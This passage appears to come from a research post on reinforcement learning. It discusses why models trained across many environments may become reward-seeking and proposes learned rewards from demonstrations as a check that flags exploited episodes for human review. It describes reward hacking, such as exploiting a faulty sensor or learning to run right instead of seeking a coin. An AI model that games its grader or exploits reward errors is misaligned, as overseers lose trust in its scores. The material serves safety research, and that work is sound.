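The variety of training environments may be part of why models become reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues argue that following the grader's preferences is a general strategy that scores well in many environments, so they expect further reinforcement learning to make models more likely to find it and rely on it. A trick that works in one of a thousand environments helps in only a small part of training, while working out what the grader will reward can help in all of them. By this reasoning, a robot arm trained on a single task is unlikely to become reward-seeking. Lambert estimates that large language-model runs use about a million environments. The argument is still mostly qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research,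 introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which would let researchers test such arguments quantitatively.

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen behaviour that developers want. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover. The improvements persisted under adversarial pressure. These results are good evidence that not all reinforcement learning threatens safety. But a reward-seeking model might do well on the same benchmarks, so it would be useful to run the contrastive test on these models too.

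### A learned reward as a check on the true one

Demonstrations contain information about what people want that the true reward may leave out. A reward learned from them could make some of that information usable after the switch to reinforcement learning. Suppose the sensor at the corridor's exit is faulty and also gives a point when the agent bumps into a certain wall. The true reward is the same for bumping the wall as for reaching the exit, but a reward learned from people walking through the doors should be lower for bumping the wall. Episodes that score high on one reward and low on the other are good candidates for human review.

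A good new solution can look as unfamiliar as an exploit. For example, a reward learned from human Go games might have flagged AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences. The learned reward can identify episodes worth examining, but a person still has to decide which ones are bad.

The check is weaker still because many different rewards fit the same demonstrations. AIRL's unrestricted f becomes the log-probability of the demonstrator's actions, so it mostly measures how unusual an action is, much as a KL penalty does. A state-only reward can contain more information about the goal, but only under strict conditions, and it would miss harm that depends on the action taken.

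The demonstrations may also leave the goal unclear. In one experiment, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. A reward learned from recordings of such levels could make the same mistake and so reward the faulty policy. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of reinforcement learning tasks and found that salient features drive how agents behave in unfamiliar environments. Demonstrations with the coin in different places would help more than further recordings of the same layout.

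A learned reward used as a check should stay out of the training objective. A policy trained on it can learn to exploit its errors too, and a high score is then no longer independent evidence. It also helps to compare several rewards learned from different demonstrations and random seeds. If they disagree about an episode, the demonstrations probably don't determine whether it is acceptable, so a low score from one reward is a reason to ask a person rather than reject the episode automatically.
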